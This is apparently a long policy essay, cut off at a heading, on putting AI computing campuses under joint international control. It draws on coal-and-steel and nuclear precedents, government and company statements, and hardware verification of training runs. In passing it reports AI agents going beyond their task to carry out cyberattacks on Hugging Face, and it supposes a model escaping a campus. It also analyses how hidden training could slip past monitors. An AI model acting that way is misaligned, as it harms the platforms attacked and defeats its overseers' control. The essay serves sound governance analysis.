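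Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang proposes an explicit rule against letting AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

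Like supervision, these proposals restrict what a system may do, regardless of who owns it. But as reported, they include no data centre inspections and no joint ownership, staffing or off-switch. Each government would only promise to restrain its own forces. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

The governments themselves have agreed to even less. In September 2026 the United States said that it and China would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither measure includes any means of enforcement or verification, and calls them confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

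By mid-November the emergency mechanism for mutual notification of serious incidents was not yet operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. Scher and colleagues propose a staged version of their agreement that begins with confidence-building and transparency, so a hotline could be an early step. It would still be far short of an arrangement in which a Chinese inspector could refuse to approve a training run in Memphis.

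### A shared authority over coal and steel

European governments once put their coal and steel industries under a common authority without buying them. Both materials were needed for war, and after 1945 France tried for years to keep the Ruhr, West Germany's industrial heartland, under international control. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community. Its executive, the High Authority, had nine members who could not take instructions from any government, and its decisions bound companies directly.

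Article 83 of the treaty left the member states' systems of ownership unchanged. France had nationalised its coal mines in 1946, while private companies owned most of the mines in the Ruhr, and the same treaty rules applied to both.

The High Authority still had considerable power over owners. It could demand information, send people to check it, and fine a company that refused or lied. It could tax production, set maximum prices and ban cartels. It also had some power over ownership itself, because companies needed its permission to merge and it could undo a merger made without that permission, if necessary by forcing a sale.

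The High Authority's powers over investment were weaker. It could stop a company from borrowing for a project that relied on forbidden subsidies, but it could not order anyone to build or close a steelworks. Its strongest power, and the closest to a limit on computing, was the production quota. If a collapse in demand put the industry in "manifest crisis", the High Authority could limit how much each company produced and fine those that exceeded their share. It needed the assent of the Council of Ministers, which represented the member governments, to do this.

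In practice, the High Authority used its everyday powers more readily than its exceptional ones. It collected its tax, made loans to companies and capped some coal prices in its early years. It also split the Ruhr's coal-selling cartel into three agencies, which continued to cooperate closely. When unsold coal piled up at the end of the 1950s, it asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis. France, West Germany and Italy opposed the request, and the Council refused it in 1959. The High Authority never imposed a production quota.

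The European Commission, which took over the High Authority's powers in 1967, eventually used its power to limit production. From 1980 to 1988, with the governments' agreement, it set compulsory quotas for steel and fined companies that exceeded them, including the German steelmaker Klöckner. The companies kept their owners throughout. This is evidence that supervision can limit an industry without a transfer of title, provided that the governments want the limit at the time.

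AI campuses would be a harder case. A fine can make surplus steel unprofitable, but a company that has finished an illegal training run still has the model and can copy it. The six members also had a common court, and national authorities enforced the High Authority's fines. The United States and China have nothing comparable. West Germany had a strong reason to accept supervision, because the Community replaced much more humiliating Allied controls over the Ruhr. The United States is under no such controls, so it would be giving up freedom it already has.

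The 1959 vote also suggests checking what happens when governments disagree. In the Community, the mines stayed free to produce what they liked. The MIRI draft handles new training runs better, because they cannot lawfully start without approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. But once a run has begun, the technical body may order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities, and each council member may veto that decision. The United States could therefore keep a run going at an American campus over China's objection. This matters most for the large runs that the technical body has exempted from the ban. Letting either country's inspectors stop a run on their own authority, and requiring both countries' consent to restart it, would fix this.

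## What host states and companies say

Several parties have to agree before a joint project can buy a campus or two governments can supervise it. At Colossus 2, they would include SpaceXAI (which owns the chips), anyone who has lent money against the chips, the US government, and the foreign government that would share control. Anthropic and Cursor would also want to know what would happen to their computing time.

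Many of these parties made public statements about AI governance in 2026. The statements concern four different things: coordination (agreeing on rules or on a pace), outside evaluators (independent people who check what a company does), a joint project, and the handover of an existing site. They are therefore not all positions for or against slowing AI down. A company can sincerely want coordination and outside evaluators and still go to court to stop a handover.

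### The United States

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. In the same speech he called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management. He met Xi later that day, and on 20 November he announced the "joint guardrails".

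These positions may be easier to reconcile than they look. KJZZ reported that Trump described the guardrails as something for "the two of us", meaning Xi and himself. He seems to object to institutions that could bind the United States, but not to a bargain he makes personally. If so, a two-member council like the one in the MIRI draft would have a better chance in Washington than a world body, though Trump has endorsed neither.

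At home, he has settled for a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

The AI dialogue with China, announced four days earlier, is also modest. The two governments published nearly identical texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Apart from the incident channel, the governments promise only to exchange views on risks and benefits. The main difference between the texts is the name, which is "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the US version and "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for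 testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would fall far short of letting each side test the other's models.

The Shenzhen meeting added little in writing. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account promised greater cooperation on AI. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Officials expected the next Trump-Xi meeting to take place at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

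The US government has endorsed limited coordination with China and voluntary auditors for its own companies, but not a joint project or a handover. Trump's policy is to keep the sites in the United States. At the briefing on 20 November he softened his ban on American data centres abroad, saying that companies could build them but would pay "a tremendous tax", as Rainey reports in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* (2026). He had not yet discussed the idea with his staff, and only Congress can impose a tax. His reason was that otherwise "China will take all of them", according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). Given that concern, he is unlikely to invite Chinese officials to help run a data centre in Tennessee.

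Some members of Congress want much stricter rules. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But under a national pause, a campus would still belong to its owner, and only the US government would oversee it.

### China

The Chinese government is much keener on new international institutions, at least in its public documents. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based there. The plan calls for more data centres, common standards for computing power, and help for developing countries that want to build up their own AI. Neither the plan nor Li's proposal calls for any state to share ownership of a computing site or give one up.

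In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). At a later BRICS summit in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, which would give developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems.

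The shared cloud is the closest of China's proposals to joint computing. But as The Daily Jagran describes it, members would share access, meaning a right to computing time. If Chinese companies owned and ran the servers, a government in Africa or South America would only be a customer, like the French ministry in the earlier example.

Xi also wants AI to remain under human control, with technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. A Chinese diplomat could cite that to argue for inspecting American campuses. But neither this nor any other Chinese statement found up to early December 2026 commits China to letting Americans into Horinger.

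A proposal that leaves China out would get a hostile reception. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for AI companies to slow down, China's state-run Global Times described this as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and keep China out of AI governance (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The accusation about motive is hard to test, but the charge of exclusion has some basis, because Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China. Beijing could say the same of Belfield's allied project, but less easily of a campus that could run only with Chinese consent.

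### One campus in Abu Dhabi and three sets of controls

In the United Arab Emirates, the host state, the operator and the regulator of the chips are different parties. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the first phase, 1 gigawatt, of a planned 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, leads the consortium building it. Under plans announced that month, OpenAI and Oracle would operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE.

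The chips come from Nvidia, and US export law continues to apply to them after delivery. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), sets out who in the country may receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies may, but the approval doesn't extend to state-owned companies or government contractors.
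- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries may, with no expiry date. They are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its cloud business Core42 may until 6 April 2027, when their approval lapses unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise.

Everyone else needs a licence to import chips or transfer them within the UAE, so G42 can't pass its chips to another Emirati company unless the transfer is licensed.

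The rule also requires G42 and Core42 to apply to keep their status if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. It doesn't explain what becoming a US company involves. Export control specialists interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such language before. The phrase might mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting the sensitive parts of the business under a separate American board.

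Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. The company says only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with the rules. June Park, a political economist in Singapore, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the current status without restructuring, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

This campus is not converted under the definition in the first section. Emirati law governs the land, American companies run the machines, and the US government decides who may receive the chips. Moving the chips to an unapproved user would require an American licence and, in practice, the cooperation of local Emirati authorities, so the two governments have something close to joint custody over the chips' movement. But the American operator decides what training to run and needs no permission from either government.

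Washington's power over G42 would also take effect more slowly than the deadline suggests. The approval covers the receipt of chips, and the rule does not require G42 to return those it has already installed. Without the approval, G42 would lose new deliveries, and a campus without deliveries falls behind within a few years because new chips are so much faster than old ones.

Saudi Arabia has weaker terms than the UAE. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, holds a licence that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user, while the UAE has a standing status written into the regulations. Park suggests that the UAE's closer defence ties with the United States and the American export control officer stationed in the UAE may explain the difference. Having an official who can check where chips go apparently makes Washington more willing to send them, as supporters of inspection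 would predict.

The Emirati government has accepted all this in exchange for chips, and it has said little about international control. On 15 November it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The declaration is a form of coordination with Washington and does not involve outside evaluators or a joint project. The sale that G42 explored would change a company's owners but would not put a campus under the control of several states.

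The UAE is replacing its single AI campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). There may soon be less to convert as a result. If each new site is small enough to fit under a cap, the UAE will no longer have an oversized campus, for reasons unrelated to AI treaties.

### Europe and the other middle powers

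European governments want joint computing mainly because they lack computing of their own. When the European Commission announced its gigafactory fund in February 2025, it compared the plan to a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together. The Commission promised that all of Europe's scientists and companies, not only the biggest companies, could use the sites. The plan is joint only in the loose sense that public investment is shared, and it involves no claim on anyone's existing campus.

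Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, places more emphasis on rules. On 18 November he called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" and said that international frameworks were overdue. Like the leaders of Norway and Finland, he asked for coordination, and reports of his remarks include no mention of taking over sites.

Trump's tax threat gives these governments another reason to want a share. A remark at a press briefing could suddenly make an AI campus unaffordable for a European country that relied on an American company to build it. The Gulf's arrangements offer little reassurance, since even G42's terms, perhaps the best of any foreign company's, will expire. A vote in a joint body would protect a middle power better than a customer contract, provided the vote covers access to the computing. A country with a tiny share, like New Zealand's in Forethought's plan, could still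 be outvoted on every decision.

Europe also has a small precedent for a host that limits its own access. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval, according to EnterpriseAM. No Gulf state has such a "digital embassy" yet. Jesse Marks, who runs a consultancy, told EnterpriseAM that it is a lot to ask a country to accept sensitive work on its territory that it cannot see. The host of a campus that trains frontier models would want to see inside, because those models could threaten it in a way that Estonia's databases could hardly threaten Luxembourg.

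### What the companies have endorsed

OpenAI has come closer to endorsing a joint project than any other company here, but its statement dates from May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the leading developers would need to coordinate. They suggested doing this through a project set up by major governments that many existing efforts would join, or through a collective limit on how fast AI capabilities could grow each year. They also wanted an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most advanced systems. They did not discuss who would own the data centres of the companies that joined the project.

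In July 2026, OpenAI responded to an open letter from employees of AI companies by saying that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes the statement.

By September Amodei thought that point had arrived. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His two reasons were that AI was beginning to help build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task by carrying out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

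An Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

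None of these steps would take control of a campus away from its owner. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether a company keeps its promises, but their role does not include stopping a training run. Amodei's plan changes none of the six rights, although an evaluator who worked at Colossus 2 every day would learn much more about the site than satellite images show.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei turned to principles for legislation and to what Anthropic had done voluntarily. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself, even as it hopes to set an example of safe practice. A joint project is supposed to remove the incentive to race, which evaluators inside competing companies wouldn't do.

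Altman agreed in September that the industry needs to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorses the whole plan and that Musk's outlines no policy.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. In January 2026 he had described a more ambitious international effort, modelled on CERN, in which leading researchers would take the last steps towards AGI together. This was a hope about how scientists might work, and it included no plan for Google's data centres.

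Meta's position is less clear. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay against a "handover" of society to AI, but it doesn't show whether Meta supports or opposes handing a campus to governments.

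| Company | Coordination on pace | Outside evaluators | Joint project | Handover of a site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, with employee-like access | Floated in 2023 | No statement found |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, with employee-like access | Not among Amodei's three steps | No statement found |
| Google DeepMind | Supports Amodei's call | Google signed the accord on auditors | Hassabis favours a CERN-like effort | No statement found |
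| Meta | Sees no need for a general slowdown | Signed the accord | No statement found | No statement found |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | Musk: "Dario is right" | Signed the accord | No statement found | No statement found |
| Nvidia | No statement found | Signed the accord | No statement found | No statement found |
| Microsoft | No statement found | Not a signatory of the accord | No statement found | No statement found |

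An auditor under the accord differs from an embedded evaluator under Amodei's plan. Companies are free to ignore the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic have made more specific promises about access, but those are also voluntary. Nobody seems to have made the companies an offer, so the empty last column doesn't show that all of them would refuse a handover.

### Why an owner or a host government would refuse

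National control is easiest to defend on security grounds. Every foreign official who can enter a campus, read its code or approve its training runs is another person who might steal the model weights, and such a theft cannot be undone. Amodei wants a slowdown, but he also wants stronger protection against model theft and insists that the slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. Trump believes that the most advanced AI must stay in American hands. Joint custody could perhaps give a foreign government an off-switch without access to the weights, but someone would have to build that system and persuade both sides to trust it.

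Speed is another argument for keeping the present owners. SpaceXAI probably had the first chips at Colossus 2 running in about eight months, whereas the EU was slow even to start on its gigafactories. A company can also respond quickly when something goes wrong, because it doesn't need to convene a council. But those who want a cap want slower progress at the frontier, so they may welcome a committee that takes three months to approve a training run.

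Investors would object most loudly. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and a treaty with China would not remove that duty. At the revenue that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a site with recent chips, a campus the size of Colossus 2 could take in revenue equal to its construction cost in about a year and a half, so its owner would be unlikely to sell at cost. Companies that want to sell shares have a further problem, because buyers would need to know whether a treaty could take away the computing the company depends on. Anthropic, for example, filed for a stock-market listing in October, and its existing investors expected a valuation of $1.5 to 1.75 trillion, according to EnterpriseAM.

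Another objection to international control is that it would weaken democratic accountability. Americans can vote out a president or a member of Congress who mishandles AI, but not a joint council in Geneva or a foreign government with a veto. In the November midterm elections, voters from both parties used this power to oppose unlimited data-centre construction. More than 500 moratoriums on data centres now exist across the United States, according to The Vanguard USA. However, while voters near Colossus 2 may be able to affect its turbines and water supply, they have no say in which models it trains.

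I think a quick compromise makes sense on investors' rights but not on security. Governments can settle a dispute over price with money, but no payment would recover a stolen model.

### What might change their interests

Cost-sharing is a weak argument in Washington at the moment. Trump says that the companies building data centres are "making so much money they don't know what to do with it", and no foreign partner could match what they spend. Cost-sharing might matter more if investors lost interest in AI and left half-finished campuses for sale. Governments could then buy stakes cheaply, but they would also take on the electricity costs.

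Access is worth more to China and the Gulf. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. If that policy lasts, supervised computing time at a jointly controlled campus might interest Beijing more than another dialogue. Washington could stop that access, a risk G42 already faces. Beijing would presumably ask for a veto over the campus in return, and it has some bargaining power because it controls exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium. Just before the Shenzhen summit, it had threatened countermeasures over the latest American chip restrictions.

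The UAE might accept a third party at its campus if that secured its supply of chips beyond April 2027. Abu Dhabi fears losing control of G42 to an American buyer. An arrangement in which both governments had to consent to large training runs could look attractive by comparison, since it would give the Emirates a formal role they don't have now.

Trump claims the United States is ten years ahead of China in making chips. If he believes it, he has little reason to share a campus with Xi. A Chinese lead, or even a close race, would make a mutual limit more valuable to Washington, but it would also strengthen the case for racing. The companies' position is similar. Amodei could support a limit that binds Chinese campuses as tightly as American ones, but not one that lets them catch up.

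An accident is the most likely cause of a sudden change, and small ones may already have had an effect. The Hugging Face attack helped persuade Amodei. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails. By late November he was announcing joint ones, after a series of technology outages that led him to replace the White House cyber director. The timing suggests a connection, but the summit with Xi came in between and could also explain the change.

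A worse accident would not necessarily lead to joint control. If a model escaped from an American campus and caused serious damage, the government could use national emergency powers to shut the site or take it over within days, long before diplomats had agreed on a voting rule. After a takeover, foreign governments would have to negotiate with a military power instead of a private owner.

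## Does joint ownership achieve more than inspection?

The United States once offered to hand its most dangerous atomic plants to an international body. In January 1946, when no other country had an atomic bomb, a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson asked five consultants how to bring atomic energy under international control. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

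Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) argued in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that an international authority should own and run the dangerous atomic plants itself. These consultants had begun by trying to design an inspection system, but seven weeks later they unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard. Their work, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, is still the fullest case that joint ownership achieves something inspectors cannot.

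### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The argument starts from the fact that power reactors can also make plutonium, and plants that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. A promise to use such a plant peacefully is therefore only as reliable as the government that makes it. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which draws lessons for AI from the period, Zaidi and Dafoe note that many proposals for international control began with this dual use.

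Barnard and his fellow consultants doubted that inspectors could catch a government that broke its promise. Inspectors can't search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of, so they would need to know as much as the operators. But people with that knowledge would rather build things than inspect them. A single plant that enriched uranium by gas diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants expected Americans to resent such scrutiny as much as anyone else.

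Under inspection, governments would keep competing for uranium and know-how. Each would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run all the enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do safer work, such as medical research, under its licence. Only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so a national one would be illegal whatever its purpose. If a government opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be the warning, or "red light", and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for.

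The plan still included inspection. The Authority would survey the world for uranium and might ask an international court for access to a suspicious site. The plan also relied on the apparent rarity of rich uranium deposits, since bombs required uranium. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

Legal title added little security in this plan. Most of the security came from the ban on national plants, control of a scarce material, and a staff that did its own research and so knew what cheating would look like.

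### How the American plants would have changed hands

The report covered existing plants as well as future ones. The Authority was to own and operate plants like those at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, which made plutonium. It would take control of raw materials first, then production plants, and finally work on explosives. In the meantime, it might keep accounts of what the American plants produced.

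Knowledge would be shared in stages. During the negotiations, other governments would learn enough to judge whether the plan could work. The Authority would receive most of the remaining science when it was founded, industrial know-how when it took over production, and the design of the bomb at the end. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosure might save a well-equipped rival up to a year on a five-year weapons programme.

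Barnard and colleagues left the timetable to negotiation, and their plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start. Some American facilities would close, some would pass to the Authority, and others would get counterparts abroad to keep a balance among countries. If the plan collapsed halfway, the transferred plants would still be on American soil, which reassured Washington and presumably worried Moscow.

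An AI treaty that converted campuses in stages would face the same difficulty. Most of the biggest known sites are American, so China would have to accept that they would stay within Washington's reach for a long period. The 1946 transfer was easier in another respect, because the US government already owned Oak Ridge and Hanford and only hired companies to run them. It did not have to buy out a private owner such as SpaceXAI.

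### Baruch's version and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. Truman refused to give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. The Authority would run the plants and own the material they made, though not necessarily the buildings. The equivalent for an AI campus would be an international body that runs the campus, whether or not it owns it.

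His main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He wanted no great power to be able to veto them. His reason was that there would be little warning. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only twelve months. The speech was well received in public, but according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

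Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six months, according to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Each state would punish violators within its own borders (Papers Past, *Soviet's Proposal*). The United States, the only country with stocks to destroy, wanted working controls before it gave anything up. Gromyko complained in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) that the American plan aimed at a monopoly and put off the ban indefinitely.

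The Soviet Union was more flexible on inspection than on ownership. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But Moscow never accepted an international owner, because it expected the Authority to have an American-led majority that could interfere in the Soviet economy.

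On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that included Baruch's proposals (Kihss 1946). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed, according to the US energy department's history on OSTI. The United States later proposed suspending the commission's work altogether, according to the record of a UN Security Council debate.

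Perhaps no plan could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would not have given up the bomb and did not expect Truman to give up his. If Gromyko was right, the failure is almost no evidence about whether joint ownership works better than inspection, because nobody tried it. It does suggest that inspection is easier to agree on, since Stalin would accept inspectors, at least on paper.

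### What inspectors found in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Governments instead built the system the consultants had warned against. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants that states and companies own. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material, and the agency checks these declarations with seals, cameras, samples and visits.

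Nuclear inspection has a good record in many countries. Japan and Germany, for example, have run large nuclear industries under inspection for decades without building a bomb. But neither government seems to have wanted one, so their record is weak evidence that inspection would stop a government that did.

Iraq wanted a nuclear bomb, but inspectors who visited its declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year reported nothing wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. One of its methods used large electromagnets, as Oak Ridge had during the Second World War, and most experts had assumed that nobody would use it again. In 1990 Iraq had also begun a plan to make one bomb quickly by extracting highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted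 it.

International operators who worked at Tuwaitha every day would have been more likely to notice both. The agency instead asked states for more access. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples in countries that accept it.

Inspectors in North Korea succeeded in detecting a discrepancy in the government's account of its plutonium. The government said in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams in a single operation, but samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency pointed to several operations, and so possibly to more plutonium. When the agency asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused. It later froze its plants under a deal with the United States, expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, and tested a bomb in 2006. The government could have expelled an international owner's staff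 just as easily.

Iran's case fits the consultants' argument best. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and governments argued over its purpose for more than twenty years, because the treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium. The 1946 plan would have made Natanz illegal from the day construction began. The inspectors' measurements were good. They confirmed that Iran kept to the limits of a 2015 agreement, and after the United States left it in 2018, they reported Iran's rise to 60% enrichment, which is close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment sites. Iran then suspended cooperation, and the agency could no longer say where the enriched uranium was.

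Inspectors missed a hidden programme in Iraq, and in the other two countries they had evidence that nobody acted on in time. Joint ownership would mainly have helped with the first kind of failure. A ban on national enrichment would have provided the legal clarity missing in Iran, and a treaty can include such a ban without creating an international owner. But countries will accept a ban more readily if joint plants supply them with fuel.

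### The same chips train models and serve them

The consultants' claim about dual use applies almost unchanged to AI. The philosopher Wesley Holliday says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at the Stargate campus in Texas. The chips that trained it can equally well be used to answer customers' questions, so an owner can switch from serving a model to training one without changing the building.

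In October 2026, Holliday and more than two dozen other researchers proposed halting the training of frontier models for perhaps ten years, during which factories would produce only "inference-only" chips. These chips would restrict certain operations that training needs, and might run only approved models. A campus refitted with them would be little use for a forbidden training run, so there would be much less reason to convert it to joint control.

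The 1946 report similarly proposed that states run reactors on "denatured" fuel, which they could not easily use in a bomb. Three months later, Baruch warned in a speech that the public overestimated the method, according to Atomic Archive's text. A hostile team of engineers would need to test inference-only chips before anyone relied on them. The chips already installed are also a problem. The world's data centres hold about 20 million AI chips, according to *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues), which cites Epoch AI and projects that the number will double roughly every nine months.

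### What chip-use verification could do in 2026

If the same chips are used for both training and serving models, inspectors have to tell the two uses apart. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written in summer 2026, lists claims that an owner might have to prove: that a group of chips is only serving models, that the model being served has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, builds tools to verify such claims, so it has an interest in the idea's success.

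*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft that asks experts to point out its mistakes, describes how a check could work between governments that distrust each other:

1. Devices on the network cables record digital fingerprints of the data that passes between servers. The operator cannot later change its story without breaking the match.
2. The operator stores the full data on its own premises.
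3. The inspectors choose a random sample, and the operator must put those records into a sealed computing environment.
4. That environment repeats the calculation and reports only what both sides agreed it would report, for instance that the result matched.

Both sides can physically examine the recording devices, and neither has to trust the other's chips. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the aim is to make any cheating either very likely to be detected or too small to matter, even if the cheater is a state with the best hackers in the world.

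Random checks are good at exposing large-scale cheating. If 5% of the recorded work were illicit and every illicit item failed its check, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. If only 0.1% were illicit, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. But random checks cannot find work that never crosses a monitored cable.

How good would the tools have to be? *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three thresholds. Its author would want at least one of them met before feeling confident that checks on model-serving would substantially slow training with today's algorithms:

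- The operator proves what more than 95% of the site's computing, or of its memory, is doing.
- The operator wipes the chips' memory every few minutes. Training builds up its results over many steps, so frequent wipes would keep destroying them.
- Inspectors recompute the outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of the capacity remains for smuggling out hidden data. If that means a share of the output, a gigabyte of answers could conceal at most 100 kilobytes.

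The author knew of no prototype that reached any of them.

Whether even 95% is enough depends on what the treaty forbids. At Colossus 2, the unexplained 5% could amount to some 55,000 H100-equivalents. At peak speed, these chips would take about three and a half months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold in Forethought's treaty, and nearly a year at a third of that speed. That would give inspectors a reasonable chance of noticing. The same chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about two and a half hours, so a strict treaty needs much better tools than a lenient one.

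The trials so far are tiny compared with a large AI campus. Amodo was testing network recorders and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, while Colossus 2 would have about 6,000 racks if it used only 72-chip servers. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team was trying to defeat the checks and publishing its findings, including failures.

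*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described engineers who were still working on verification technology in August, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) urged the US government to speed up that work. The tools were still not ready to deploy by 1 December, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026). David thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that verification would allow the centres to switch back on. He says he is not an expert and used AI heavily for the post, but his assessment agrees with the other sources.

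### What a joint operator would know that an inspector would not

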